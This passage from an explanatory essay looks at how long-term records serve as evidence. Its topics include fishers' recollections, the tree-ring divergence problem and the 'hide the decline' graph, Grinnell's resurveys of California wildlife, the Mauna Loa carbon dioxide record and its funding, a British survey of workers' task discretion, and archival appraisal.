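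Using such stories may also require more than the speaker's consent. Surveys of fishers usually rely on individual consent. Project Seagrass' *BECCA Learning Hub* offers a model statement under which people can skip questions or stop at any time, and researchers publish their names only with separate permission. But a tradition may belong to a family, a clan or a whole nation, so one willing speaker may have no right to share it. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, recognises Indigenous peoples' right to control their traditional knowledge. Researchers therefore need to agree with the community beforehand who will keep the recordings, who may hear them and what may appear in print. Anonymity protects fishers, but it can deny a story's owners credit for it, and it leaves later readers unable to tell whose account they have.

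### When memory is the best record there is

For many places, interviews are the only record available, even though critics can point to the Philippine seahorse fishers and the inflated catches in Queensland as evidence of bias. In Indonesia's Wakatobi National Park, fishers gave dates and locations for sightings of dugongs, large plant-eating sea mammals, as far back as 1942. No official research record went back nearly that far, according to the World Economic Forum (2017).

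Castello and colleagues also describe three fisheries in the Congo Basin that had no catch data. Interviews with about 100 fishers in each pointed to declines of 65 to 80 per cent over half a century. If these fishers exaggerated at the Queensland rate, the real declines would be about 55 to 74 per cent. The rate may well differ in the Congo, but it would have to be several times higher for a stable fishery to seem to have lost two thirds of its catch.

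Official figures existed for the Yangtze, but different people had collected them in different ways, with little overlap in time. In *River Dolphins Can Act as Population Trend Indicators in Degraded Freshwater Systems*, Turvey, Risley and colleagues (2012) used the 2008 interviews to compare three species by the same measure. They asked when each person had last seen a baiji, a paddlefish and a Reeves' shad, once an important commercial fish, and collected more than 330 dates for each. As a species disappears, fewer people have a recent last sighting, so the falling part of the curve of last-sighting dates traces its decline.

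Only about half of the answers were a single calendar year. To keep the vague answers, the researchers picked a year at random from a range, such as 1983 to 1993 for "20 years ago", although this would blur a sudden collapse. Last sightings peaked in 1982 for the baiji, 1983 for the shad and 1974 for the paddlefish, then fell at rates that did not differ significantly between the three species. The fishers' dates fit a later study of the paddlefish, reported by Mongabay (2020), which used a river survey and older records to conclude that the species was functionally extinct by 1993 and had died out by 2010.

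The last-sighting method fails for animals that people still see. Ninety per cent of the fishers surveyed about the Yangtze finless porpoise had seen one that year, so their last sightings showed almost nothing about its decline.

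## When does a proxy stop tracking what it measured?

A fisher's last sighting of a baiji is a proxy for the number of baiji, and it works only while sightings and numbers fall together. Every proxy depends on a link like this, such as the link between a signature and an official's judgement, or between a tree ring and a summer's warmth. The link can weaken while the record looks the same. From about 1960, tree rings from some northern forests stopped tracking rising temperatures, and climate scientists have argued ever since over how far they can trust older rings from the same forests.

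### From wood to degrees

Trees near the cold edge of a forest, in the far north or high on a mountain, grow more in a warm summer. Researchers sample trees there because in warmer places the rings may depend mainly on rain. They take thin cores from living trees, add dead wood from the ground or from lakes, and match the patterns of wide and narrow rings to date each ring to a calendar year. Then they measure each ring's width or maximum density, which occurs in the wood that forms late in the summer. Density usually follows temperature better, because width also depends on how well the tree grew in earlier years.

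The next step is to remove the effect of age. Rings usually become narrower and slightly less dense as a tree gets older, regardless of climate, so researchers fit a smooth curve to this trend and keep only the departures from it. But the curve can also fit a slow change in climate and remove that too. In the Harz mountains of northern Germany, 92 series of density measurements from spruces, covering 1809 to 2020, rise with age instead of falling, apparently because the climate warmed as the trees grew old. Fitting a curve to that rise could remove the warming along with the age effect.

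Researchers then calibrate the record with a regression over the years that have both tree rings and thermometer readings. If summers that are 1 °C warmer go with a ring index 0.1 higher, and the average index is 1, the result is:

estimated temperature = average temperature + 10 × (index − 1)

A medieval ring with an index of 1.05 would then indicate a summer 0.5 °C warmer than average.

To test the formula, researchers hold some years back from the regression and compare its estimates for them with the thermometer. The usual score is the reduction of error (RE), which asks how much better the estimates are than simply guessing the calibration period's average every time:

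RE = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the estimates ÷ sum of squared errors of the guess)

A perfect record scores 1, and one no better than the guess scores 0. Here are invented temperatures, in °C, for two records over four test years, after a calibration period that averaged 10.0.

| Test year | Thermometer | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
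| 3 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 10.9 | 10.3 |

The squared errors add up to 0.40 for record A, 1.59 for record B and 2.98 for the guess:

RE of A = 1 − 0.40 ÷ 2.98 = 0.87

RE of B = 1 − 1.59 ÷ 2.98 = 0.47

Record B passes the test even though it shows only 30 per cent of the warming since the calibration period, because guessing 10.0 every year gives much larger errors in a warming climate. A stricter score, the coefficient of efficiency, compares the estimates with the average of the test years. Record A still scores 0.45 on this measure, but B falls to −1.18.

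In *Resolution and Frequency-Dependent Climate Signals in an Arctic Tree-Ring Temperature Reconstruction*, Edwards, Anchukaitis and colleagues (2025) calibrated density measurements from Alaskan spruces on 1950–1985 and tested them on 1986–2021. The reduction of error (RE) was 0.32, and 0.72 when they swapped the periods. The coefficient of efficiency, a stricter score, was within 0.01 of the RE both times, which implies that the two periods had similar average temperatures. The test therefore shows that the trees follow year-to-year temperature changes, but it provides little evidence of how they would respond to a large, lasting warming.

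### The trees fall behind

Gordon Jacoby and Rosanne D'Arrigo first described the problem in Alaskan white spruces in 1995. Three years later, Keith Briffa and colleagues reported in *Reduced sensitivity of recent tree growth to temperature at high northern latitudes* that it was widespread. They averaged tree-ring records from 314 northern and mountain sites into eight large regions. Wood density followed summer temperature closely from year to year, but from the 1960s its long-term trend fell increasingly below that of measured temperatures. The gap was widest in Siberia.

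Researchers call this the divergence problem. In *On the 'Divergence Problem' in Northern Forests*, D'Arrigo, Wilson and colleagues (2007) use the term for both a gap in trend and a loss of year-to-year agreement. Alaskan trees also showed the loss of year-to-year agreement. The correlation between year-to-year changes in their ring widths and in summer temperature fell from 0.62 for 1910–1969 to 0.31 for 1970–2002. The share of the variation that temperature accounts for is the square of the correlation, so it fell from 38 per cent to about 10.

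The damage depends on whether the cause is new. Take an imaginary forest whose index rises by one unit per degree until summers are 0.5 °C above the 1900–1950 average, and by half a unit per degree beyond that. Researchers who calibrate on 1900–1950, when summers stayed below that point, will conclude that one unit always means one degree. In a medieval century 1.5 °C above the average, the index would stand at:

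0.5 + (0.5 × 1.0) = 1.0

If a past century was 1.5 °C above the average but an estimate from trees is only 1.0 °C, the estimate is half a degree too low. If the present is also 1.5 °C above the average, a graph that uses trees for the past and thermometers for today will wrongly show the present as a record.

The error can also go the other way and exaggerate past warmth. If pollution has halved the trees' response since 1960, a warming of 1 °C raises the index by only half a unit. A regression on those years would treat each unit as 2 °C, so a medieval century 0.5 °C warmer than average would appear 1.0 °C warmer. D'Arrigo and colleagues warn of this bias, and many researchers avoid it by leaving recent decades out of the calibration. But this also removes the warmest years from the test, which are the ones that could show how the trees respond to warmth.

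In 2004, Edward Cook and colleagues looked for earlier cases of divergence by splitting 14 long ring-width records into a northern and a southern group. The two groups had followed similar trends since medieval times, but after about 1950 the northern group declined while the southern group didn't. This suggests a recent, probably human, cause. The evidence is weakest for the medieval period, which matters most, because few trees survive from then and because the two groups would also have agreed if warmth had weakened the response of both.

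### What might have changed

Drought is the explanation with the best local evidence. As the link between the Alaskan trees' growth and temperature weakened, the correlation between their growth and summer rainfall rose from slightly below zero to between 0.3 and 0.4. At eight other Alaskan sites, growth declined more often where it was warm and dry. At two sites in southern Alaska, some trees grew faster as the climate warmed while others nearby grew more slowly. Differences in soil moisture could explain why nearby trees responded differently, but a change in the air above the whole region could not.

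Trees may also have an upper limit to the warmth they can use. At one site in Canada's Yukon Territory, ring width increased with July temperature up to 12.4 °C and then decreased. If that curve is symmetrical, Julys of 11.4 °C and 13.4 °C leave rings of the same width, and nobody can tell from the wood which occurred. D'Arrigo and colleagues later became more cautious about the 12.4 °C figure because it came from one corrected version of the temperature record at Dawson, the nearest weather station. Another correction of the same readings shows less warming, and so a smaller divergence from the tree rings.

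Less sunlight is a plausible cause in the far north, where the growing season is short and trees may lack light. Clouds and air pollution reduced the sunlight reaching the ground by an estimated 4 to 6 per cent between 1961 and 1990. The timing fits, but sunlight has since recovered in many places. If dimming were the main cause, the trees in those places should have begun to catch up.

The evidence for direct damage from pollution is weaker. Sulphur dioxide changed how spruce and fir in the Bavarian Forest responded to climate, but those trees grew at low altitude and served as a proxy for rain. Briffa and colleagues also suspected the thinning ozone layer, which lets through more ultraviolet light, but they found only marginal correlations in some northern regions, using satellite data that began in 1979, well after the divergence. In Siberia, another group blamed heavier winter snow, which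 melts later and delays the start of growth.

D'Arrigo and colleagues concluded that divergence was unlikely to have a single cause. They pointed to forests that any general explanation would have to exclude, such as the Siberian pines at Sol Dav in Mongolia, whose rings widened as the climate warmed. Wilson and colleagues built a Northern Hemisphere record from 15 local tree-ring records that showed no divergence. Between 1970 and 2000, the combined record showed warming of 0.18 °C per decade, compared with 0.32 °C in the annual thermometer average. The gap disappeared when they compared the record with daytime maximum temperatures from May to August.

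This is good evidence that part of the divergence came from comparing trees with the wrong temperature, but it is weaker evidence about the Middle Ages. Researchers who choose sites because they match recent temperatures will get a match, but those sites may not have tracked temperature accurately a thousand years ago.

### Nine forests in the Rocky Mountains

The records that Briffa and colleagues used ended in 1983, before most of the recent warming. For *Exorcizing Divergence in Tree-Ring Density Along the Rocky Mountains*, Kunz, Torbenson and colleagues (2026) returned to part of the same region. They sampled at least 50 living spruces at each of nine sites, from Utah and Colorado to the Arctic. They calibrated ring density against thermometer records from 1893–1950, then measured how far the two diverged in later years. With the 1998 method, the temperatures estimated from the wood were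 more than 1 °C too low by 2020. The team then changed the method one step at a time.

| Drift of tree-ring estimates from thermometers, 1951–2020 | Northern sites | Southern sites |
|---|---|---|
| Age curve from 1998, April–September temperatures | −1.49 °C | −1.14 °C |
| Newer age curve, same months | −0.90 °C | −0.38 °C |
| Newer age curve, best months for each site | −0.33 °C | −0.12 °C |

The choice of months makes sense biologically, since we can't expect wood density that depends on August temperatures to reflect a warmer April. Kunz and colleagues also chose the months by correlating year-to-year changes, which leaves out the long-term trend, so their method didn't guarantee the better match. The choice of age curve is more open to doubt, because a researcher could pick whichever curve best reproduces recent warming. It is less arbitrary here because other studies in the region had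 already used the same curve.

Kunz and colleagues also credit their larger samples, which include young trees as well as old ones. Their figures support this less well, because using all the trees instead of only the oldest reduced the 1984–2020 drift from 0.97 to 0.86 °C in the north but increased it from 0.66 to 0.74 °C in the south. Site location probably mattered more. Most of the northern sites from 1998 were 221 to 822 metres lower than the nearest new ones and therefore perhaps 1 to 5 °C warmer, so cold limited the trees' growth less.

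At the southern sites, part of the problem is real. The tree-ring trend now matches the temperature trend, but when the researchers combined the four sites, the year-to-year correlation with temperature was no longer significant in the 1980s and 1990s. The remaining differences between the tree-ring and thermometer records increasingly follow a drought index. A matching trend is less trustworthy where tree growth no longer tracks temperature from one summer to the next.

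On this evidence, much of the divergence in North American density records came from the methods, and drought explains some of the rest. The nine sites are all in one mountain chain, so they can't show whether the same is true in Siberia.

### Measuring single cells

Another response is to measure the wood in finer detail. Laboratories usually measure density with X-rays, which blur the narrowest rings. In *Fennoscandian tree-ring anatomy shows a warmer modern than medieval climate*, Björklund, Seftigen and colleagues (2023) measured the walls of individual cells in 188 living and dead pines from northern Sweden and Finland. Their record covers 1,170 years and explains 71 to 79 per cent of the variation in measured summer temperatures, compared with 63 per cent for an existing X-ray record.

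Pines across the region lost much of their canopy in the winter and spring of 1902–1903 and grew extremely narrow rings for some years afterwards, which provided a useful natural test of both records. The X-ray record shows those summers as colder than they were, while the cell measurements still match the thermometer readings.

The X-ray record shows exceptional warmth from 850 to 1100 and a present only somewhat above average, while the cell record shows modest medieval warmth and a much warmer present. At these sites, the older X-ray method seems to have made the medieval period look too warm, which is the opposite of what a weakening response to heat would do.

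Björklund and colleagues accept that finer measurement alone can hardly explain so large a difference, and the two records don't use exactly the same trees. They also argue that their version is more credible because it agrees with climate models. That agreement is reasonable support as long as nobody then uses the record to check those models. At a 2024 conference, Björklund, Seftigen and colleagues extended the conclusion to Siberia's Yamal Peninsula in *Fennoscandian AND Yamalian tree-ring anatomy shows a warmer modern than medieval climate*.

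The Alaskan study by Edwards and colleagues isolates the effect of resolution better because they analysed the same cells in several ways. They measured about 14.9 million cells from 57 trees and averaged them in bands either 10 or 80 thousandths of a millimetre wide. In 96 per cent of the rings, the late-summer wood was narrower than the wider band, which therefore also included cells from earlier in the season.

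Narrow bands gave an average mid-July to mid-August temperature of 7.3 °C for 1150 to 1850. Wide bands gave 8.5 °C, close to the 8.7 °C from older X-ray measurements at the site. Blurring alone can therefore account for most of the difference between the old and new estimates, and it makes the warming since 1850 look smaller. But the calibration covers only 72 years, too few to prove that the narrow bands follow slow changes better.

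Cell measurements may also suit old timber. Klesse, Björklund and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Ring Anatomy Improves the Reliability of Temperature Reconstructions Using Relict Wood*, compared them with X-ray density measurements on recent wood and on wood about 5,000 years old. According to Edwards and colleagues, cell wall size seems unaffected by decay that can distort X-ray density.

### Fifteen teams, the same trees

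An experiment published in 2021 tested how much a reconstruction depends on the choices of the people who make it. Fifteen research groups received the same nine collections of tree-ring widths, covering the past 2,000 years. Each group made its best estimate of summer temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere without knowing what the others were doing.

Nine groups used every measurement, and the others discarded some, such as those from trees with few rings. Nine groups used all nine sites, while one used only five. Eleven tried to reconstruct temperatures from June to August, and the rest chose other months. The groups also removed the age trend in different ways, and no two calibrated against exactly the same thermometer data.

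All fifteen results show cooling after large volcanic eruptions, and their average has a correlation of nearly 0.8 with thermometer readings since 1794. But their temperature estimates differ widely. For the summer of 536, which followed a major eruption, the estimates range from 0.4 to 3.4 °C below the 1961–1990 average. For 2012, they range from 0.2 to 1.7 °C above it.

The size of the divergence also varied among the fifteen reconstructions. Three were about 0.4 °C too cold for the 1990s and three others followed the warming closely, although one of those had thermometer readings spliced into it. All fifteen started from the same tree rings, so the analysts' decisions must have produced part of the difference. The spread between them still understates the uncertainty, because any fault in the trees would affect all of them.

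### The 1999 graph

In an e-mail dated 16 November 1999, the climate scientist Phil Jones described preparing a graph of the past 1,000 years for the cover of a WMO report on the climate. He had used a "trick" of adding thermometer readings to each series from 1981 onwards, and to Briffa's from 1961, to "hide the decline". The decline was in Briffa's tree-ring record, at a time when thermometers showed warming. In November 2009, somebody published the e-mail without permission, among about 1,000 from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Many readers mistakenly thought it meant that temperatures had fallen and scientists had concealed it.

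The graph left out the part of Briffa's series after 1960 and continued the line with thermometer data. Its caption listed natural archives and instrumental records as sources but did not mention the cut or the join. A reader who had seen the tree-ring estimates fall below measured temperatures would have had reason to question the estimates for earlier warm centuries too.

The university commissioned two inquiries. A panel under Lord Oxburgh examined the unit's science and found no deliberate malpractice. Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010), in *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, examined the scientists' conduct and concluded that the graph was misleading. They did not object to cutting a series short or joining it to thermometer data, as long as the graph, its caption or the text makes this plain. They also noted that scientists use "trick" to mean a clever way of solving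 a problem, which is how Jones explained the word.

Russell and colleagues did not doubt the scientists' rigour and honesty, but found "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness". They rejected the charge that the unit had hidden the divergence problem from other scientists, since its own papers discussed it, as did the IPCC's 2007 report. Briffa and colleagues had published their paper on the problem the year before the graph appeared.

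The critic Andrew Montford argued in *Climategate Inquiries* that these two inquiries and a third by a parliamentary committee were hurried and had unclear terms of reference, and that the organisers took too little care to make them balanced and independent. One complaint was that the Royal Society had let the unit suggest papers for examination. This matters more for the verdict on the unit's science than for the graph, because anyone can compare the published line with the missing data.

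RealClimate (2010), a blog written by climate scientists, objected to the review calling the WMO cover graph iconic, saying it had been completely obscure until the e-mails appeared. That limits how many people the graph can have misled, but the IPCC had used a similar one in its 2001 assessment.

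## What makes a survey repeatable a century later?

Researchers have to rely on tree rings to estimate medieval summer temperatures because nobody measured them at the time. Since then, a few people have deliberately made records for future scientists. The zoologist Joseph Grinnell, who directed the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1908 to 1939, was one of them. His teams travelled around California recording which animals lived where.

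Grinnell's *The Methods and Uses of a Research Museum* (1910) describes how his museum's collectors kept records. They wrote their notes on the day of the observation, in carbon ink on one side of loose sheets. They described the surrounding plants, the animal's behaviour and anything else that might help someone study the species, and they took photographs. Each specimen had a tag, which nobody was allowed to remove, with the exact place, the date, the collector's name and a number that matched the notes. The museum spent more time on these records than on collecting the animals. Grinnell had noticed how little some eastern museums knew about specimens they had acquired before about 1885.

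Grinnell thought the museum's greatest value would appear only after "many years, possibly a century". Farming, irrigation and logging were about to change the wildlife of the West, and nobody had made such a record of the Atlantic states in time. The notes survived, but no one examined the full collection until 2004, according to Audubon's *Retracing the Steps of a Century-Old Expedition*. Steven Beissinger and colleagues at Berkeley then realised they were the future students Grinnell had written for, and set out to revisit every site they could identify.

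### Four nights without a catch

If a species is missing from old notes, it may have been absent, or the collectors may have missed it. Ecologists call the chance that a survey records a species that is present its detection probability. If the chance is p on each night, and the nights are independent, the chance of missing the species on all of n nights is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a species that is present has a 30 per cent chance of being caught on any one night, four nights of trapping will miss it 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). Bringing that risk below 5 per cent would take nine nights. A species missed in the old survey can seem to have spread since then, and one missed in the new survey can seem to have disappeared.

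Researchers can correct for sites where the collectors missed a species if the collectors recorded each night's catch separately. Suppose they trapped at many sites for two nights, and caught a certain mouse at 30 sites on the first night and 30 on the second, but at only 9 sites on both. Of the 30 sites where the mouse was known to live from the first night, they caught it at 9 on the second, so the nightly detection probability is about 9 ÷ 30 = 0.3. Over two nights, they should catch the mouse at about 51 per cent of the sites where it lives (1 − 0.7²). They caught it at 51 sites (30 + 30 − 9), so it probably lived at about 100.

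A list of the 51 sites alone would not allow this calculation. The method also assumes that the mouse did not move into or out of sites between the two nights, and that it was equally easy to catch everywhere. If it was common at some sites and scarce at others, most repeat catches would come from the sites where it was common, so the estimated detection probability would be too high and the estimated number of occupied sites too low.

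### Yosemite and the Mojave

*Impact of a century of climate change on small-mammal communities* (Moritz, Patton and colleagues, 2008) used nightly records in this way to compare Grinnell's survey of Yosemite National Park with a new one, at sites spanning 3,000 metres of elevation. Half of the 28 small mammal species had shifted their upper or lower limits upwards, by about 500 metres on average. Species from low elevations had mostly expanded their ranges uphill, while those from high elevations had lost the lower part of theirs. Because the park was protected, changes in land use were largely ruled out as an explanation.

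Minimum temperatures in the park had risen by about 3 °C. Air usually cools by roughly 6 °C for every 1,000 metres of elevation, so a move of 500 metres is about what we would expect if the animals were following the temperature. Later surveys elsewhere in the Sierra Nevada and around Lassen Peak showed that temperature did not explain every shift. Iknayan and Beissinger report in their presentation *Effects of Recent Climate Change on Terrestrial Vertebrate Ranges in California* that it explained the shifts of high-elevation mammals but not those of low-elevation ones, which were more closely linked to changes in vegetation.

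Losses in the Mojave Desert were more severe. *Collapse of a desert bird community over the past century* (Iknayan and Beissinger, 2018) compared field notes, most from 1917 to 1947, with surveys of 61 sites from 2013 to 2016. Sites had lost 43 per cent of their bird species on average. Of 135 species, 39 now occupied significantly fewer sites and only one, the common raven, occupied significantly more. Sites where rainfall had decreased most tended to lose more species.

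Together, the old surveys had a 57 per cent chance of recording a typical species present at a site, compared with 94 per cent for the new ones. Correcting for this difference therefore makes the estimated decline larger.

| A typical Mojave bird species | Early surveys | 2013–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of sites occupied | 24% | 11% |
| Chance that the surveys record it where present | 57% | 94% |
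| Share of sites where surveyors would find it | about 14% | about 10% |

The uncorrected notes would show a fall of about a quarter, while the corrected estimates show a fall of more than half, so much of the estimated loss depends on birds that nobody recorded. Six of the 61 sites had no early survey, so the model had to estimate their past from the other sites. But the North American Breeding Bird Survey, an independent count that volunteers repeat every year, also shows a large decline, with numbers of typical dry-land birds down 46 per cent since 1968.

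Small mammals in the same desert have remained stable, according to *Exposure to climate change drives stability or collapse*. The study used data on 34 mammal species at 90 sites (Iowa State University, 2021). If the early notes generally made the past look richer than it was, the mammals should appear to have declined too. This is only a partial check, because trapping mammals and counting birds can produce different errors.

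Beissinger, MacLean and colleagues (2023), in *Concordant and opposing effects of climate and land-use change on avian assemblages*, resurveyed birds in two regions that people have transformed. Around Los Angeles, where Grinnell had surveyed birds from 1895 to 1904, the average number of species per site fell from 64 to 41. In the farmland of the Central Valley, it fell only from 47 to 44. An earlier analysis of the Central Valley had found a gain of about two species per site, so the direction of a small change can depend on the model, but it would take a much larger error to account for the loss of 23 species around Los Angeles.

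Even Grinnell's notes had gaps. The early collectors described vegetation only in words, so Iknayan and Beissinger could not test whether small-scale changes in plant cover had affected the birds. The researchers also had to reduce the modern bird counts to "found" or "not found" to match the old notes.

### Surveys without visit records

*Shifting Heights*, a study of alpine marmots, revisited areas that others had surveyed in 1982. The old data showed where marmots had been seen but not on which visit, so the researchers had to assume that detection was as good in 1982 as in their own survey 40 years later. If it was worse, the marmots were more widespread in 1982 than the study suggests.

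*Comparing Historical and Contemporary Observations of Avian Fauna* used a 1948 survey of birds on the Goose Island archipelago, off British Columbia. The survey had no measure of how long or how hard anyone had searched, so the researchers could compare each species' share of all the birds recorded, but not the total number of birds. Those shares would be the same even if the population of every species had halved.

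Sometimes the people who did the first survey can supply details missing from its records. For *Pacific Northwest birds have shifted their abundances upslope*, Benjamin Freeman wanted to repeat a survey from the early 1990s, and two of the original surveyors supplied details of how and where they had worked. This is possible after 30 years, but after a century anyone repeating a survey has to rely on the notes alone.

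### The carbon dioxide record

Two surveys a century apart can show that birds disappeared, but not when. A continuous record can show the timing, but it needs funding every year. In 1958 Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California began measuring carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa Observatory, high on a Hawaiian volcano, when the level was 313 parts per million (ppm). In 2025 the monthly average passed 430 ppm for the first time, according to KVIA, a US television station. *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* (Morgan and Keeling, 2025) describes the record as a continuous chain of observations across two generations. The second author, Ralph Keeling, is Charles David Keeling's son.

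Keeling's original instrument measured how much infrared light the air absorbed. The response of such an instrument drifts, so operators regularly feed it reference gases, which contain a known amount of carbon dioxide. Suppose gases with 420 and 440 ppm give readings of 50 and 60 on the instrument's scale, and outside air gives 56. The air is six tenths of the way from the first gas to the second:

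420 + 0.6 × (440 − 420) = 432 ppm

If every reading is 3 units higher the next day, the gases will give 53 and 63 and the same air will give 59, so the result is still 432 ppm.

The reference gases can change over the years, so laboratories check the cylinders they use daily against others they use less often, and check those with an absolute method based on pressure and volume. NOAA's *Trends in CO2* links to the WMO's central calibration laboratory, which NOAA runs and which supplies a common scale to stations around the world.

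NOAA has measured alongside Scripps at Mauna Loa since 1974. If one series jumps and the other does not, the cause is probably an instrument or a cylinder rather than the air. A second series doesn't help when a problem affects the whole site. In November 2022, lava cut the observatory's road and power line and stopped both series until the two laboratories set up instruments on the neighbouring volcano, Maunakea.

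Funding cuts have also interrupted the carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa. In 1963, federal cuts to the US Weather Bureau, which then ran the observatory, threatened its research (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2025). The record has no monthly values for February to April 1964.

Recent reports on the Mauna Loa observatory's funding can seem to conflict because some describe the president's requests and others describe Congress's actions. On 30 June 2025 the Trump administration published a budget proposal for the 2026 fiscal year with no money for NOAA's climate research, and Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that Mauna Loa would lose its funding. By mid-August, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio, Congress had left NOAA's budget largely intact. The observatory was still measuring in 2026, when Scientific American reported a new record level of carbon dioxide and a second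 proposal to cut the observatory's funding, for the 2027 fiscal year. In June 2026, *Michigan researchers, boaters count on NOAA data. Trump wants to cut $1.3B* (La, 2026) still described the wider cut to NOAA as a proposal.

The administration had twice proposed ending funding for the Mauna Loa observatory but had not closed it by August 2026. That month, NOAA's website still listed it among the agency's observatories, and Monroe's *The Keeling Curve*, the record's page at Scripps, still described the record as daily. The measurements survived the first proposal, but that does not guarantee funding for the year that began in October.

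NOAA makes the Scripps measurements possible, but KVIA reports that Schmidt Sciences and Earth Networks also help pay for collecting the data and maintaining the record. If NOAA left, Scripps could look for money to keep its instruments on the mountain or move them elsewhere in Hawaii. A move would cause a break in the record, but researchers could measure the difference between the two sites by running both at once for a time.

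*Donald Trumps war on climate science has staggering implications* (2025) reports that the proposals for 2026 included large cuts to climate research at the National Science Foundation. In June 2026, *Scientists lose critical climate monitoring in oceans along nation's coastlines* (Hammerschlag, 2026) reported that the administration was dismantling a $386 million network of ocean sensors, including those off Oregon and Washington. *Alaskans Reel From the Loss of National Science Foundation Ocean-Monitoring Instruments* (Dobbyn, 2026) describes the loss of deepwater instruments off Alaska, the fastest-warming US state. A later government could buy new sensors, but the ocean record would still have a gap for the missing years.

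### How much say do workers have?

Social scientists can repeat a question in much the same way as ecologists revisit a site. Britain's Skills and Employment Survey has asked workers about their jobs eight times since 1986, most recently in 2024. Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, in *What is Happening to Participation at Work*, use it to follow task discretion, employees' ability to take decisions about their immediate work. Interviewers ask how much influence people have over four things:

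- how hard they work
- what tasks they do
- how they do them
- the quality standards they work to

Each answer scores from 1 to 4, with 4 for "a great deal". The researchers average the four scores, round the result, and count a 4 as high discretion. Someone who answers "a great deal" three times and "a fair amount" once averages 3.75, which rounds to 4.

| | 1992 | 2012 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
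| Employees with high task discretion | 62% | 44% | 34% |

The 1992 figure comes from *Who's thriving, who's struggling and who's stuck at the kitchen table*, an article by the Welsh research institute WISERD. The share fell sharply between 1992 and 2001, changed little until 2012, then fell again in each of the next two waves. Since 2017 it has fallen especially steeply among care workers, sales staff and associate professionals such as technicians.

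Chance alone is unlikely to explain the latest fall. The survey had 3,200 respondents in 2012 and 2,824 in 2024. For simple random samples of that size, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.5 percentage points. The true margin is larger, because the sample is more complicated and some respondents were self-employed, but even a margin of 5 points would be only half of the 10-point fall. A greater concern is that only 32 per cent of the people selected in 2024 gave an interview. The researchers weighted the results to correct for small differences in response by sex, age and occupation, but this can't correct for unmeasured differences.

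The researchers also tried to keep the surveys comparable. The early surveys covered only people aged 20 to 60, so the researchers left out the older workers included in later ones. The latest round included online interviews, but they used only the face-to-face ones because people may answer differently online. The surveys still differed in one way, because in 2024 interviewers could question two people at an address instead of one.

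The same words can mean different things to different generations. If workers get used to having less say, some may describe as "a great deal" what their predecessors would have called "a fair amount". The survey would then understate the decline, just as young fishers can overlook the loss of large fish. Rising expectations would have the opposite effect. The four questions also do not identify who or what took over the decisions, so an office repeating them with its own staff would need to ask that separately.

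### What the records share, and what they cost

Each of these records has a fixed point that allows later comparison, and enough detail about the method to correct for changes in it.

| | Grinnell's surveys | Carbon dioxide record | Skills and Employment Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | Named sites | Reference gases and one main site | The same four questions |
| Basis for corrections | Notes from each visit | Calibration readings and a second laboratory | Response rates, weights and type of interview |
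| Main cost | Time spent on notes, then storage | Staff and instruments every year | A new round of interviews every few years |

All three also depended on recording things that seemed unimportant at the time, such as nights with empty traps, readings of a gas whose composition the operator already knew, and the number of people who refused an interview. Leaving these out is a tempting way to save money because it doesn't change that year's results.

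The notebooks were the cheapest of the three to keep once the fieldwork was over. They survived decades of neglect because paper costs little to store and the observations stayed valid without a renewed grant. The other two can fail after a single bad budget. According to the National Centre for Social Research's *Skills and Employment Survey 2024*, the survey has no dedicated funding. Two government departments, a research council and the employment relations service Acas paid for the latest wave. It came seven years after the previous one, the longest gap in the series, and because Brexit and the Covid-19 pandemic both fell within that gap, the survey can't separate their effects on working life.

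*Is the Job Quality Gender Gap Narrowing*, another report from the 2024 survey, argues that the government could monitor job quality regularly at comparatively low cost by using the national surveys it already runs. This would make the series less dependent on new grants. But changing surveys could change who is questioned and how, so the old and new surveys would need to overlap for at least one year.

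## Who decides which office records survive?

Grinnell's notebooks lasted a century because a museum wanted them. Most offices destroy their old job descriptions and case files, usually under rules approved years earlier. The US National Archives has long estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of federal records are worth keeping permanently. MetaArchivist cites an internal analysis in *The Two Machines* that put the share at 1.23 per cent.

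Archivists call this judgement appraisal, and they rarely apply it to single documents because there are too many. The imaginary benefits office with 600 applications a week creates 31,200 files a year. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 2,600 hours, more than one archivist works in a year. Archivists therefore judge whole series, such as all of an office's refused applications. They record the result in a retention schedule, which can cover files not yet written. The schedule states how long to keep each type of record and when to destroy it.

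In the United States, an agency drafts a schedule and submits it to the National Archives, whose staff appraise the records. If the agency wants to destroy any, the Archives publishes a notice and invites comments. One notice gave the public until 30 July to comment on a set of proposals (National Archives, 2026). The Archivist of the United States, who heads the Archives, then weighs the agency's needs, the rights of the government and private people, and the records' historical value (PolicyRisk, *Government's Spring Cleaning*, 2026). The Archivist also issues General Records Schedules for records that many agencies have in common (National Archives, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about the General Records Schedules*).

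### Jenkinson, Schellenberg and Cook

Hilary Jenkinson, of Britain's Public Record Office, argued in a 1922 manual that archivists should not choose which records to keep. He reasoned that records are good evidence because officials made them to do their work, not to inform historians, and that an archivist who picks among them adds a personal view of history. He wanted the office that created the records to decide what to discard, based only on whether it could carry on its business without them.

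An office that chooses which of its records to keep may have something to hide. Steinwall (1986), in *Appraisal and the FBI Files Case*, describes how Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agents used memos marked "Do Not File" to request permission for illegal break-ins.

T. R. Schellenberg, of the US National Archives, gave archivists the task of choosing which records to keep. In a 1956 bulletin, he distinguished a record's value to the office that made it from its later value to others. The later value is evidential if the record shows how an organisation worked, and informational if it contains information about people, events or conditions. An FBI file on a radical group can have both kinds of value, because it shows how agents used wiretaps and what the group's members argued about.

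Schellenberg's method requires archivists to guess what future researchers will want, but nobody who filed a naval logbook in the 1860s could have foreseen a computer reconstruction of the weather. Steinwall has a different objection, that Schellenberg told archivists to satisfy the government's needs before those of scholars and the public.

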